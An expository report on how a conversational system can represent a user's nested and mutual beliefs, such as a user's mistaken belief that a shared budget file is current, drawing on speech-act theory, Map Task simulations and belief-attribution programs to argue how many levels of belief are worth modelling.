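# How a conversational system should model a user's beliefs to infer the user's goals

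## What nested and mutual beliefs are, and why they bear on a user's goal

A conversational system is a program that people question or instruct in ordinary language, such as a railway enquiry service or a language-model assistant that edits files and sends email. To be useful, it has to infer the user's goal, which the wording of the request often leaves unclear. People base their requests on what they believe about the world, about their own knowledge and about what the system knows. A system that assumes the user shares its beliefs can infer the wrong goal, or infer the right goal but fail to notice that the requested action will not achieve it.

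To avoid these errors, the system needs nested beliefs, which are beliefs about someone's beliefs. For example, the system might believe that the user believes a file is current. Psychologists call the wider ability to attribute beliefs, goals and other mental states to others, and to predict behaviour from those states, "theory of mind".

The problem came to computing from philosophy. J. L. Austin, Paul Grice and John Searle developed the ideas behind speech-act theory, which treats an utterance as an action (a promise, a warning, a request) and ties its meaning to what the speaker intends the listener to recognise. In 1978, Perrault, Allen and Cohen's *Speech Acts as a Basis for Understanding Dialogue Coherence* described OSCAR, a program that planned requests and statements using a model of its user's beliefs. Two years later, Perrault and Allen's *A Plan-Based Analysis of Indirect Speech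 Acts* reported a program that played the clerk at a railway information desk and inferred travellers' goals. During the 1980s the subject widened into user modelling, the study of what a program should record about the person using it, which Kass and Finin surveyed in *Modeling the User in Natural Language Systems* (1988). Pollack's *A Model of Plan Inference That Distinguishes Between the Beliefs of Actors and Observers* separated the beliefs of the person acting from those of the person interpreting the action. The question has returned with language-model assistants that work on a user's files and code, and *BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such assistants notice that a request rests on a mistaken belief.

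### Belief, goal, request and plan

Perrault and Allen write B_A(p) for "A believes that p", where p stands for any statement. A can believe p, believe its negation ¬p, or have no view either way. For a system S, B_S(p) means that S treats p as true when it chooses what to do, and doesn't imply that S has an inner life. Cohen and Perrault (1979) acknowledge in *Elements of a Plan-Based Theory of Speech Acts* that their axioms describe an idealised believer, who draws every possible conclusion from his beliefs and never contradicts himself. A real user may know that the shared drive updates overnight and that a correction came this morning without connecting the two facts.

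Kass and Finin define a goal as a state of affairs that the user wishes to achieve. A plan is a sequence of actions or events that should bring it about. A request asks for an action, which is usually one step of a plan. Perrault and Allen give each action preconditions, which must hold for it to succeed, and effects, which become true once someone performs it. Requesting is also an action of this kind. The speaker gets the hearer to believe that the speaker wants the hearer to do something, and relies on the hearer to decide to do it. Perrault and Allen's definition of requesting doesn't include why the speaker wants the action, so the hearer has to infer the reason.

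Perrault and colleagues give the example of someone who asks where the nearest service station is. If the station is closed, "It's closed" is a good answer because the person replying has inferred that the questioner wants to use it. "Two blocks east" answers the question as worded but would mislead on its own.

Ruan and colleagues give a similar present-day example. A programmer sees an error saying that Python cannot find a software package, concludes that the package is missing and asks the assistant to reinstall it. The package is installed, but the program is running in a different Python environment. Reinstalling the package would not fix the error, but an assistant that considers why the programmer asked would have a reason to check the environment. When the same team annotated real coding conversations, they judged about 47% of user instructions incomplete or incorrect for the underlying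 task. The assistants recognised the problem and adapted in only 19.1% of those cases. The team calls the study exploratory. Its count also includes unstated preferences and things the user could not see, so it does not give a rate for false beliefs alone.

Both cases follow from a principle that *UserHarness* (2026) adopts for modelling users: people act on their beliefs rather than on reality, and belief and goal together determine the action. To infer the goal from an action, an observer therefore has to assume something about the belief first, and if that assumption is wrong, the inferred goal may be wrong too.

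### Knowing that, knowing whether and knowing what

English uses "know" for several different relations, and a system that talks to people needs to keep them apart. Perrault and Allen separate three:

- **Knowing that.** A knows that p if p is true and A believes it: p ∧ B_A(p).
- **Knowing whether.** A knows whether p if A knows that p or knows that ¬p.
- **Knowing what.** A knows what fits a description if exactly one thing fits it and A believes, of that very thing, that it is the one.

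Cohen and Perrault illustrate the last of these with a train's departure gate. A traveller may believe that the train has a gate without knowing which gate it is. The first belief is written B_U(∃x: the gate is x), with "there is" inside the belief, and knowing the gate is written ∃x: B_U(the gate is x), with "there is" outside it. A clerk can believe that the traveller knows the gate, or knows whether something is true, even if the clerk doesn't know the answer. Questions depend on such beliefs, because it makes sense for a system to ask a user which file holds the corrected figures only when the system doesn't know but believes that the user does.

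Models of users start from belief rather than knowledge, because a person can only know something that is true. If the system records that the user knows the file is current, it must also treat the file as current. Perrault and colleagues point out that a representation based on knowledge therefore cannot express a disagreement between the system and the user. Negation has the same problem, because on Perrault and Allen's reading, "the user does not know that the file is old" also implies that the file is old.

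### The budget request, level by level

A user writes "Send the budget to Dana". Earlier in the conversation, the user mentioned this morning's correction to the totals, but the copy on the shared drive dates from yesterday. The user is asking the system to send a file, but the likely goal is for Dana to have the correct totals. Sending the shared copy achieves that only if the copy contains them. Let p be the statement "the copy on the shared drive has the corrected totals", S the system and U the user.

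- **Level 0** is what the system believes. The general form is B_S(p). Here the file's date points the other way, so the system holds B_S(¬p).
- **Level 1** is what the system believes the user believes: B_S(B_U(p)), "the system believes that the user believes the shared copy has the corrected totals".
- **Level 2** is what the system believes the user believes the system believes: B_S(B_U(B_S(p))), "the system believes that the user believes that the system believes the shared copy has the corrected totals".

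Level 3 adds one more step, back to the user: B_S(B_U(B_S(B_U(p)))).

The evidence gets weaker at each higher level. The file's date directly supports level 0. The user's remark shows that they believe the totals are now right, but not where they believe the right version is, so level 1 also depends on assuming that they think the correction reached the shared drive. The only evidence for level 2 is that the system has not mentioned the file's date and the user has not warned the system about it.

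The first row of the table below shows the case as it stands, and each later row changes the belief at a single level.

| Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | A fitting reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| B_S(¬p) | B_S(B_U(p)) | B_S(B_U(B_S(p))) | Hold the email, say that the shared copy dates from yesterday, and ask where the corrected one is |
| **B_S(p)** | B_S(B_U(p)) | B_S(B_U(B_S(p))) | Send the file |
| B_S(¬p) | **B_S(B_U(¬p))** | B_S(B_U(B_S(p))) | Send yesterday's copy and say which version went |
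| B_S(¬p) | B_S(B_U(p)) | **B_S(B_U(B_S(¬p)))** | Show the date and time on the file and ask the user to check that the correction was saved there |

In the third row, the user knows that the shared copy is old but thinks the system believes it is current. A user who wanted Dana to have the new totals would then have good reason to warn the system. The lack of a warning suggests that the user wants yesterday's version sent, perhaps because Dana is checking what changed. This is the least certain of the four replies, because the user may have forgotten to give one.

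The last row applies when the system has already said the file is out of date and the user thinks the system is wrong. Repeating the claim would not persuade the user, so the system has to show its evidence.

Three of the rows contain a belief mismatch, meaning that the system's belief about a relevant fact differs from the belief it attributes to the user. The mismatch is at level 1 in the first and last rows. In the third row, it is one level higher and concerns what the user thinks the system believes.

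The term does not specify who is right. Ruan and colleagues define their "belief-reality mismatch" against the actual state of the task, which a test's designers know. A system in use can compare the user's beliefs only with its own, and the file's date could be wrong.

A question about nested beliefs doesn't always require nested reasoning, because the beliefs at each level are often the same. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about test questions of the form "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" If all four saw the cake's last move, and saw one another see it, the answer is where the cake went.

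Authors number the levels differently. Cohen and Perrault count an agent's own belief as the first level, so they say that handling a disagreement takes two levels, lying takes three, and suspecting a lie takes four. This report counts from zero, so those cases reach levels 1, 2 and 3. Street, Siy and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*, also start at one, so their second order is level 1 here. You and colleagues count only the belief verbs in the question, so their first order is level 1. In *OmniToM* (2026), order 0 is a fact of the story, order 1 a character's belief, and order 2 a belief about a belief. These match the levels here if the reader of the story stands in for the system. Even then, tests built on stories usually pass from one character to another, whereas level 2 here comes back to the system itself.

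### Mutual belief and common knowledge

Two parties mutually believe p when both believe it, both believe that the other believes it, and so on without end:

B_S(p) ∧ B_U(p) ∧ B_S(B_U(p)) ∧ B_U(B_S(p)) ∧ B_S(B_U(B_S(p))) ∧ B_U(B_S(B_U(p))) ∧ …

Clark and Marshall, in *Definite reference and mutual knowledge*, take the list from the philosopher Stephen Schiffer, who wrote it for knowledge, and note that it works equally well for belief. They add that neither party can see the whole list, only a one-sided version of it. The system's version is B_S(p), B_S(B_U(p)), B_S(B_U(B_S(p))) and so on, with the same p at levels 0, 1, 2 and upwards. In the budget case, this version fails at level 0 because the system does not believe p, that the shared copy is current. The user may well hold the user's version and take p as settled between them, which would explain why the request is so short.

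For a belief to be mutual, both parties must hold it and each must know that the other does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) compares two ways Betty might tell Fred and Barney that she will be in town tomorrow. If she emails each man separately, both believe it, but neither knows that the other does. If she sends a single message to both, it is common ground between them. Likewise, the user and the system might each have noticed the date on the budget file without knowing that the other had. Once the system writes "the shared copy is yesterday's" and the user answers "yes, I know", the belief is mutual.

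A remark can therefore matter even when it tells the listener nothing new about the world. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), a waiter spills gravy on a guest's gown and says that it was his fault. He could tell from her face that she already knew this, but he wanted her to know that he knew he was at fault.

The endless list of nested beliefs can also be stated finitely. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Common Ground* gives the example of Ken and Maggy, who have agreed to meet at the British Museum at noon. Each must assume that x is true, where x is the statement that they both believe (a) that they each expect to meet there at noon and (b) that x is true. Because x refers to itself, it generates every further layer. Clark and Marshall warn that the shorter wording does not reduce the checking, since anyone verifying x layer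 by layer must still go through the whole list.

Common knowledge has the same structure, with "know" in place of "believe", so it requires p to be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this requirement is too strong for conversation, since two people can treat it as settled between them that Napoleon was Greek. The user and the system could mutually believe that the shared copy is the corrected one when it isn't, and the system would then send Dana the wrong totals without either of them noticing. Clark and Marshall use "mutual knowledge" for knowledge with endless levels of "I know that you know", but Lederman (2017), in *Common Knowledge*, follows the now standard usage, in which people mutually know something as soon as they all know it.

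Researchers disagree about whether anyone ever has an endless stack of beliefs. Lederman thinks the worry about infinity is weak, because people hold infinitely many beliefs without effort. For every number n above zero, for example, he believes that no one has seen Santa Claus exactly n times. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a different objection, that being entitled to infer the next layer is not the same as believing it. Some authors stop after three layers and call the result mutual belief. Clark and Marshall argue against any cut-off. In their series of cases about a cinema listing, two people's beliefs match down to a given layer, but the speaker still cannot count on the listener to pick out the right film.

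## Choosing how many levels of belief to represent

A system that stores nested beliefs has to stop at some level. Each further level lets it distinguish cases it would otherwise treat alike, but also requires it to infer more beliefs from weaker evidence. Philosophers have argued that no stopping point is completely safe. Most researchers who built dialogue systems or studied recorded conversations concluded that level 2 is deep enough, provided the two parties are cooperating.

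### The changed film listing

The argument against stopping at a finite number of levels began with Grice's 1957 definition of meaning, in which a speaker intends to affect the listener through the listener's recognition of that intention. Clark and Marshall recount that P. F. Strawson and Searle found counterexamples that small repairs to the definition could handle. Schiffer then showed that new counterexamples were always possible if speaker and listener shared only a finite number of layers of knowledge. He put mutual knowledge into the definition instead.

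Clark and Marshall build the same kind of case for everyday descriptions. Ann and Bob read in the early edition of a newspaper that *A Day at the Races* is showing that night at the Roxy cinema, and they discuss the film. Ann later sees that the late edition corrects the listing to *Monkey Business*, and she marks the correction in blue pencil. Bob then picks up the late edition and sees her mark, without knowing that Ann is watching him. That afternoon she asks whether he has ever seen "the movie showing at the Roxy tonight".

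Ann knows that the film is *Monkey Business* (level 0). She knows that Bob knows it, because she saw him read the correction (level 1). She knows that Bob knows that she knows it, because he saw her mark (level 2). But Bob does not know that Ann saw him read the correction, so he supposes that she thinks he still expects *A Day at the Races* (level 3). He could reasonably decide that she chose her words for someone who expects the old film, and answer about that film instead of *Monkey Business*.

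A system that stored only levels 0 to 2 would miss the risk because all three agree. Adding level 3 fixes this case, but not one in which Bob marks the correction, Ann reads it, Bob sees her reading it, and Ann sees him in a mirror without his noticing. In that case, levels 0 to 3 agree and level 4 does not. Anyone can extend the series by giving one person another glimpse that the other doesn't know about.

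Ruling out misunderstanding altogether would require checking every level in the series. Clark and Marshall accept that a speaker who checked as far as level 3 would seldom go wrong, because the deeper levels usually agree once the first few do. But they doubt that people normally check even that far. They remark that anything more complex than level 3 can be "obliterated by one glass of decent sherry". In one study they cite, at most half of the twelve-year-olds could handle thoughts with the nesting of level 1, and fewer than a third could handle level 2. Yet children of six to eight can often use phrases such as "the dog" successfully. The comparison is imperfect, because the study required children to talk about nested thoughts explicitly. Clark and Marshall think people instead look for an event that settles every level at once, such as reading the correction together.

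### What each design can express, and what it costs

*Agents That Model Agents*, a paper on software that controls mobile networks, states the designer's choice as a formula. *Agents That Model Agents* (2026) picks the depth d that gives the largest value of

V(d) − ℓC(d)

where V(d) is the advantage of modelling d levels, C(d) is the computing cost, and ℓ reflects how quickly the system must respond. The paper settles on level 2. At level 1, a controller can read another controller's claims but cannot estimate how distorted they are, and beyond level 2 network measurements no longer anchor the predictions. In conversation, V depends on how often the two parties' beliefs differ at a given depth and on how much harm a wrong guess does.

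**Unlimited nesting.** A logic of belief with no depth limit can express everything in the film case. Some versions also attach a time to each level, so they can represent what Fred believed at three o'clock about what Doris would believe at six. Carletta (1991), in *A State-Based Representation for Belief Modelling in Dialogue*, considers this flexibility desirable when designers cannot predict how deep the reasoning will go.

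*Generating efficient belief models for task-oriented dialogues* (Taylor, 2018) describes a simple map-reading task in a logic of nested beliefs. The paper dates from the mid-1990s, although the posted copy is dated 2018. A theorem prover could derive the intended conclusions, but following a whole dialogue took too much computation. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that the computation required grows exponentially with the depth of nesting. Each level adds only one more set of beliefs to store when there are two parties, but in a larger group the number of sets multiplies at each level because everyone can have beliefs about everyone else.

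A system can instead store "the user and I mutually believe p" as one item. Lee and Wilks, in *An ascription-based approach to Speech Acts*, credit Cohen and Levesque (1985) with making mutual belief a primitive operator, one that the program's rules use directly instead of building it from simple beliefs. Clark and Marshall suggest that people similarly remember one item and derive any particular layer of belief when they need it.

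This takes few resources, but each item can only be present or absent. The item for the film would be absent, so the system would have no record that Ann and Bob agree up to level 2.

Steel (1984), in *Discourse as planned action*, defends the one-sided form of mutual belief, which records only one party's view. A man walks to the bus stop because he believes a bus is coming, whether or not one is. In the same way, what guides a speaker is the speaker's own belief that something is mutual. For a system S and a user U, Steel's definition reads:

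B_S(B_U(p)) ∧ B_S(B_U(B_S(p))) ∧ B_S(B_U(B_S(B_U(p)))) ∧ …

Steel starts the list at level 1, leaving out B_S(p), because people can treat something as settled while privately disbelieving it. For example, two people can talk about the candle on the table between them even if one knows it is an electric fake. The budget request has the same form, so one entry for level 0 and one for all higher levels would describe it.

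Steel also proves that this endless list can follow from five assumptions. Take a situation that makes anyone in it believe p, as sitting in front of a lit candle makes people believe that there is a candle. The system must believe that:

1. the situation has this effect on anyone in it;
2. the user believes that it has this effect;
3. the user is in the situation;
4. the user believes that the system is in it;
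5. the user believes that the user is in it.

From these five assumptions, the system can infer that the user believes p. When it reasons as the user would, it arrives at the same assumptions, so it can repeat the argument at every deeper level of belief.

*Scorekeeping in an Uncertain Language Game* (DeVault and Stone, 2006) objects both to one-sided mutual belief and to a fixed depth. Once the two parties' records can differ, someone can construct another Roxy case. Designers also have no recorded conversations that show what the speakers believed about each other's beliefs, so they cannot check whether a system's deeper entries are right.

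Their own program, COREF, works with a user to identify objects on a screen. It tracks the state that the conversation's moves have produced, much as two people playing chess by email could settle a dispute about the board from their messages. Suppose one partner calls the target a diamond, meaning the shape on playing cards, and the other takes it to mean a jewel. When the first partner adds that the diamond is red and the screen shows no red jewel, the second can correct the earlier interpretation. This approach handles ambiguous remarks well but helps less with the budget request, where the wording is clear and the problem is an unstated belief about the shared drive.

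McEleney (2006), in *User modelling in dialogue systems*, describes a planner that stores each level of belief separately. It chooses a remark by looking several turns ahead, and a plan of n steps uses n levels. To predict the user's reply, the planner uses what it thinks the user believes. To predict what answer the user expects in return, it goes one level deeper. In *Mutuality*, another part of the same thesis, McEleney observes that alternate levels are usually almost identical, because both parties hear each remark and update their beliefs together. If alternate levels are exactly identical, the planner needs only two sets of beliefs and can search the possible continuations once instead of repeating the search from several points of view.

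The thesis gives as an exception a travel agency that offers extra legroom when others in town do not, so a customer who judges by the others expects none. At level 0, the system believes the agency offers extra legroom. At level 2, it believes the customer thinks the system believes the agency does not. McEleney counts from one and calls these levels 1 and 3. If the planner copied level 0 into level 2, it would model a customer who believes there is no extra legroom but thinks the system believes there is. With separate levels, the planner can expect the customer not to ask and can raise the subject itself. A simpler system could do the same with level 1 alone, which already shows that the customer doesn't know about the legroom.

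Storing more levels doesn't help if the system updates them badly. According to *Belief revision*, also from the thesis, the planner treats a statement as evidence of what the speaker believes and records it at every second level, but doesn't change the listener's own beliefs, so it cannot handle conversations about misconceptions. If it told a user that the budget file was out of date, it would model the user as knowing the system's opinion but still believing that the file was current.

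ViewGen, a program by Lee and Wilks, adds a nested belief only when making or recognising a plan requires one, rather than storing deep levels in advance. This saves work in ordinary conversation and still allows deeper nesting in unusual cases.

*Limiting nested beliefs in cooperative dialogue* (Taylor and Carletta, 1994) proposes a fixed limit on nesting that still allows for mutual belief. For each fact, the system stores three entries, covering what it believes, what it believes its partner believes, and all deeper levels together. Taylor calls the third entry residual mutual belief.

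If all three entries agree, the system treats the fact as mutually believed. If it has evidence that the deeper beliefs differ, the third entry becomes undefined. Three entries can represent both the budget request and the travel agency, because in each case level 2 matches every level below it.

### What the Map Task simulation needed

Taylor and Carletta tested the idea on the Map Task, an experiment in which two people have slightly different maps of the same place, with some landmarks and labels appearing on only one map. One person, the giver, has a route marked and describes it to the other, the follower. The researchers wrote programs to play both parts. The programs took turns speaking, planned their remarks and could try to recognise the plan behind a partner's remark.

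Much of the conversation is about who can place a landmark or a section of the route on their own map. For the follower, level 0 is whether the follower can place the section. Level 1 is whether the follower believes the giver can place it, and level 2 is whether the follower believes that the giver believes the follower can place it.

The researchers could choose how many levels the programs stored separately. When a program needed a deeper level, it derived that level from the two deepest it stored. For example, a program that stored only levels 0 and 1 filled in level 2 from level 0.

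The conversations then went as follows:

1. **Checking landmarks first.** The giver asked whether the follower had the palm beach, then whether the follower had the swamp. After two yeses, it said that the first section ran between them. Levels 0 and 1 were enough.
2. **Describing first and repairing later.** The giver said that the section went to the left of the swamp. When the follower didn't understand, the giver explained that the swamp was below the waterfall. Levels 0 and 1 were again enough, but the giver had to consider more possible causes of the failure.
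3. **Asking a useful question.** The follower replied, "I do not understand. Where is the swamp?" To choose this question, the follower had to recognise that the giver wanted it to be able to place the section. That rests on a level 2 belief, namely that the giver thinks the follower cannot place it yet. The follower really couldn't, so filling in level 2 from level 0 gave the right answer.
4. **Announcing success.** The giver explained where the swamp was, and the follower could now place the section. The giver didn't know this and might have gone on explaining. The follower therefore said, "OK. I am done talking about the first section."

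Only the announcement needed a separate entry for level 2. A program that filled in level 2 from level 0 would have assumed that the giver already knew, so it would have had no reason to make the announcement.

| Moment | Can the follower place the section? (level 0) | Does the follower believe the giver can? (level 1) | Does the follower believe the giver thinks the follower can? (level 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
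| After "I do not understand" | No | Yes | No |
| After the giver's explanation | Yes | Yes | **No** |
| After "I am done" | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Taylor gives another example of the third entry in use. Doris says the route goes to the left of the palm beach, but Fred has no palm beach on his map. Both start by assuming that landmarks appear on both maps, so Fred assumes that Doris expects him to understand. He cannot place this section of the route, but his third entry records that Doris thinks he can. When he says he hasn't understood, the program withdraws the assumption and changes the entry.

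Taylor and Carletta also looked for remarks that would require representing level 2 separately from the lower levels. A speaker with doubts at level 0 might say, "I'm not sure I have that swamp after all." At level 1, the speaker might ask, "Where do you think my palm beach is?" The level 2 equivalent would be "I'm not sure you believe I have that palm beach." They find it hard to imagine anyone needing to say this, and anyone who did could just say, "I do have that palm beach."

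The reason, on this account, is cooperation. A speaker often relies on the listener to recognise the plan behind a remark. If the two are cooperating, the speaker wants the listener to recognise the real plan, so the deeper levels of belief repeat what the shallower ones contain. The same applies to names, since a cooperative speaker never wants the listener to pick out the wrong swamp, and both of them know this.

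The simulation is limited evidence, because the researchers supplied the programs' strategies themselves. They also say that the recorded Map Task conversations contain few misidentified landmarks, which are the cases most likely to need deeper beliefs. Similarly, Lee and Wilks report that no exchange in Lee's study of other recorded dialogues appeared to need more than two levels of nesting, and that speakers quickly repaired mistakes about what they had in common.

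### Lies, hidden observers and the film again

An ordinary lie fits the three categories, although deception may seem the obvious exception. In Steel's example, a speaker praises a breakfast cereal while believing it is poisonous muck. The speaker disbelieves the claim (level 0), wants the listener to believe it (level 1), and wants the listener to think the speaker believes it too (level 2). Irony differs from lying at levels 1 and 2. Someone who says "Such grace, such skill" to a friend who has just dropped the eggs expects the friend to see that neither of them believes it.

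Cohen and Perrault's count implies that a listener who suspects a lie has to consider level 3. Levels 2 and 3 still agree, because the liar expects the listener to accept the claim and think it sincere. The merged entry can therefore cover both levels.

The merged entry fails when level 2 differs from something deeper. Taylor and Carletta show this with a secret Ford car:

- Ann works at Ford and knows about a prototype of a new Escort. She can still say "the latest Ford Escort" to Bob and mean the one in the showroom, because only her own belief has changed.
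- Bob turns out to be an industrial spy who has seen the prototype and discovered that Ann knows about it. He can use the phrase in the same way, because he thinks that Ann believes he knows only the showroom car.
- Ann has in fact watched Bob's visit on a hidden camera. She knows that he knows that she knows about the prototype (level 2). But he still supposes that she thinks he doesn't know about it (level 3).

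At this last stage, Ann's third entry becomes undefined, and she cannot safely use "the new Escort" for either car. Similarly, in the film case, levels 0 to 2 all point to *Monkey Business*, while level 3 points to *A Day at the Races*.

Taylor and Carletta reply that people in this position don't try to work through the levels either. Ann can ask, "Did you know the movie's been changed?" In the Ford case, she can ask Bob which car he means or use a more specific description. Asking or being more specific takes less effort than reasoning through the levels. If Ann and Bob were each hiding what they knew, neither could ask openly. They would continue to say "the new Escort" while watching for signs of doubt, and would need to keep the deeper levels separate.

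The reply is persuasive for an assistant with a cooperative user, because a short question takes little effort and makes the answer a mutual belief. But it depends on the system having some evidence that the deeper beliefs conflict. Without that evidence, the system would keep its default assumption and use the ambiguous phrase.

An assistant that bargains with a seller for its user, by contrast, isn't fully cooperating with the seller. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) names negotiation with incomplete information as a setting where deeper modelling is especially useful. But deeper modelling can also mislead. In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026), an agent assumes that its partner reasons one order below its own, so it starts from the wrong model if the partner doesn't reason that far.

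### The shallowest level for each behaviour

The level an assistant needs depends on what it is trying to do. According to Lee and Wilks, a speaker who informs someone must believe the statement and want the listener to believe it. To correct someone, the speaker must also believe that the listener believes the opposite, so the system needs level 1. The table applies the same reasoning to other behaviours.

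| What the assistant does | Shallowest level | What it must represent |
|---|---|---|
| Checks that a file is current | 0 | The state of the file |
| Corrects a mistaken belief | 1 | The user believes the opposite |
| Asks for a fact that it lacks | 1 | The user knows the answer |
| Infers the goal of a request that rests on a mistake | 1 | What the user believes the action would achieve |
| Mentions a service that the user doesn't expect | 1 | The user believes that the service is unavailable |
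| Says that it now understands, so the user can stop explaining | 2 | The user thinks that it still doesn't understand |
| Shows evidence after the user has rejected its correction | 2 | The user knows its view and thinks it is wrong |
| Treats the lack of a warning as a clue to the goal | 2 | The user thinks that it has missed a problem |
| Suspects that the user is lying | 3, which the merged entry can cover | The user expects it to accept the claim as sincere |
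| Conceals that it has discovered someone's secret | 2 | The other party thinks that it doesn't know the secret |
| Conceals that it has caught someone spying on its own secret | 3, kept separate from level 2 | The spy thinks that it doesn't realise the spy knows the secret |

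## Attributing beliefs to the user and deciding which are mutual

A system attributes a belief to the user when it adds that belief to its model of the user. It can't gather evidence for every belief, because someone who asks for a train time also believes that Tuesday follows Monday, that stations have platforms and thousands of other unmentioned things. The system therefore starts by assuming that the user shares its beliefs. It replaces some of these with beliefs typical of people like the user, and lets the user's words and actions override both. The system needs further evidence to mark a belief as mutual, because the user must also have reason to think that the system holds it.

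### Default attribution and what blocks it

Wilks and Bien (1983), in *Beliefs, Points of View, and Multiple Environments*, propose assuming by default that another person's view of a topic is the same as one's own, unless there is explicit evidence to the contrary. In their example, a user tells a system that Frank is coming tomorrow, and the system replies that perhaps it should leave. When the user asks whether Frank dislikes the system, it says that it doesn't know, but that the user thinks so. The system bases its first reply on the user's view of Frank, which it constructs by copying its own beliefs about Frank and overwriting any that conflict with what it knows the user thinks of him. To answer the later question, it consults its own view of Frank, which doesn't include whether he dislikes the system.

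Afzal Ballim and Yorick Wilks developed ViewGen around this rule, and Lee and Wilks later extended the program to goals and intentions. As Wilks, Barnden and Wang explain in *Your Metaphor or Mine*, ViewGen normally stores a person's beliefs only if they are worth reporting, which often means they conflict with its own. It would store John's belief that the Earth is flat, but not other people's belief that it is round.

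Lee and Wilks write default attribution as an action with two preconditions. For a system S and a user U, the system may add B_S(B_U(p)) if

B_S(p) and B_S(¬B_U(¬p)).

The system must believe p and must believe that the user doesn't believe the opposite. The English wording of the rule sets a weaker condition, that there is no contrary evidence.

Either version can go wrong in the budget case. If the system assumes the user also believes the shared copy is old, it will miss the mismatch between their beliefs and interpret the request as a deliberate one for yesterday's copy. Before attributing one of its own beliefs to the user, the system has to consider how it acquired that belief and whether the user could have acquired it too.

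Wilks and colleagues list three kinds of belief that the default shouldn't copy to the user: technical expertise, self-knowledge and secrets. They give the example that people know how many fillings they have but wouldn't expect anyone else to know, except perhaps their dentist. For an assistant built on a language model, the exception for expertise is very broad, since much of what it can state about tax law or file systems is specialist knowledge. Its private knowledge includes the results of its own searches and any files it has opened without telling the user.

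People also know things about themselves that the system doesn't. Wilks and Bien observe that a system that doesn't know how many teeth Frank has shouldn't conclude that Frank doesn't know either. It should record that Frank knows the number, which gives it a reason to ask him. Lee and Wilks don't attribute goals by default, because people drop a goal once they achieve it and one person's goals are little evidence of another's.

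To avoid repeating work, Wilks and Bien let a belief that the system has copied into someone's viewpoint stay there unless something contradicts it. This shortcut would be dangerous in an assistant with a lasting memory. "Frank dislikes the system" starts as the user's opinion and can end up as the system's own belief about Frank, with no record of where it came from. Wilks and Bien compare this to evidence that people come to hold beliefs without remembering any grounds for them. An assistant can avoid the problem by storing the source with each belief.

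The system doesn't have to attribute every belief it could. *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation* (2025) treats people's choice of which beliefs to attribute as a choice of explanation and measures, among other things, how much a belief caused the person's action. On that approach, the user's belief about where the correction went deserves more attention than their belief about the file's size, because the request depends only on the former.

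### Stereotypes

A stereotype is a set of beliefs that members of some group typically hold. *User modelling in dialogue systems* credits Elaine Rich's GRUNDY as the first program to use stereotypes. It gives the example of a flight-booking system that sees dozens of business travellers and dozens of tourists every day. Once the system identifies which kind of customer it has, it can retrieve a whole model from earlier conversations.

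In Lee and Wilks's example, a system that believes John is a doctor attributes to him the medical beliefs in its doctor stereotype, including beliefs about how to treat pneumonia. The default rule would work poorly here because it would give the same medical beliefs to every user or to none.

People belong to several groups at once, each with its own shared knowledge. Clark and Marshall imagine a psychiatrist of Scottish descent, who mustn't assume that another person of Scottish descent knows Freud's theory of neurosis. Similarly, a user who writes fluently about accruals probably knows accounting, but their fluency isn't evidence that they know when the shared drive updates.

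A wrong stereotype adds many wrong beliefs at once. The system should label each belief that came from a stereotype so it can withdraw them all if the user turns out not to belong to the group.

### What the user's words show

Wilks and Bien infer that a speaker who asserts p believes p, unless there is reason to suspect a lie. Lee and Wilks extend the idea to other kinds of utterance, each of which has preconditions that the listener attributes to the speaker. Someone who makes a correction must think that the listener believes the opposite, so "No, the totals changed this morning" is evidence about both what the user believes (level 1) and what the user thinks the system believes (level 2).

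The inference is weaker when the system is speaking. If it says that the coffee is on the stove, it can attribute to the listener the belief that the system believes this, but not yet the belief that the coffee is there. In Lee and Wilks's model, the listener adopts that second belief only if they hold no contrary belief and consider the speaker trustworthy.

Utterances also carry presuppositions, which are things the speaker takes for granted. A user who says "Dana has seen the corrected budget" or asks "Has Dana seen the corrected budget?" presupposes that a corrected budget exists. Presuppositions are useful evidence because they reveal beliefs that the user saw no need to state.

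How a user describes something isn't conclusive evidence of what the user believes about it. Wilks and Bien adapt a philosopher's example in which a man at a party wants to know a woman's name. He knows she doesn't drink alcohol, so the clear liquid in her glass can't be a martini. He still asks his neighbour who the lady with the martini is, because he expects the neighbour to think it is one. His description shows what he expects the listener to accept, even though he believes it is false. A user who asks for "the final version" may likewise only be repeating a file's name.

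### Revising and dating each belief

The system needs to record the source and date of each belief it attributes to the user. The source may be the default rule, a stereotype, the user's words or something the user did. When two entries conflict, direct evidence about this user should replace a stereotype, and a stereotype should replace the default. A later statement usually replaces an earlier one.

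The date matters because a belief that was true in the past may not be true now. Suppose the user said on Monday that Dana was in Leeds and on Tuesday that Dana had moved to York. The system should mark Monday's entry as outdated but keep it, because it still explains why the user addressed a parcel to Leeds. Separate tests are needed to find out whether language models follow such changes.

The system also has to distinguish a user who has changed their mind from one whom it misunderstood. If the user says "I never thought the drive updated by itself", the system was wrong to attribute that belief to them and needs to recheck anything it inferred from it, including the user's goal. A user who says "Oh, I thought it had updated" did hold the belief the system attributed to them, but no longer does.

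### Users' beliefs about their own knowledge

Users also have beliefs about their own beliefs. Logics of belief usually handle these with two introspection axioms:

- **Positive introspection:** B_U(p) → B_U(B_U(p)). If the user believes p, the user believes that they believe it.
- **Negative introspection:** ¬B_U(p) → B_U(¬B_U(p)). If the user doesn't believe p, the user believes that they don't.

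Wilks and Bien have a similar rule for what they call conscious attitudes: someone who dislikes Frank normally believes that they dislike Frank.

The axioms explain what the system can infer from a question. A user who sincerely asks "Where is the corrected budget?" believes that they don't know. If they believed it was on their laptop, then by positive introspection they would believe that they believed this. They would then believe both that they had an answer and that they had none, which a consistent believer can't do. So the user has no answer, and the system can't attribute its own answer to them by default. This inference applies only to sincere requests for information, not to a teacher's test questions or to "Can you send it?", which is usually a request for action.

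Negative introspection fails if "believes" is replaced with "knows". A user who wrongly thinks that the shared copy is current doesn't know that it is, because it isn't. They don't realise that they don't know, so they have no reason to ask. A system therefore can't treat the absence of a question as a sign that the user has the facts right.

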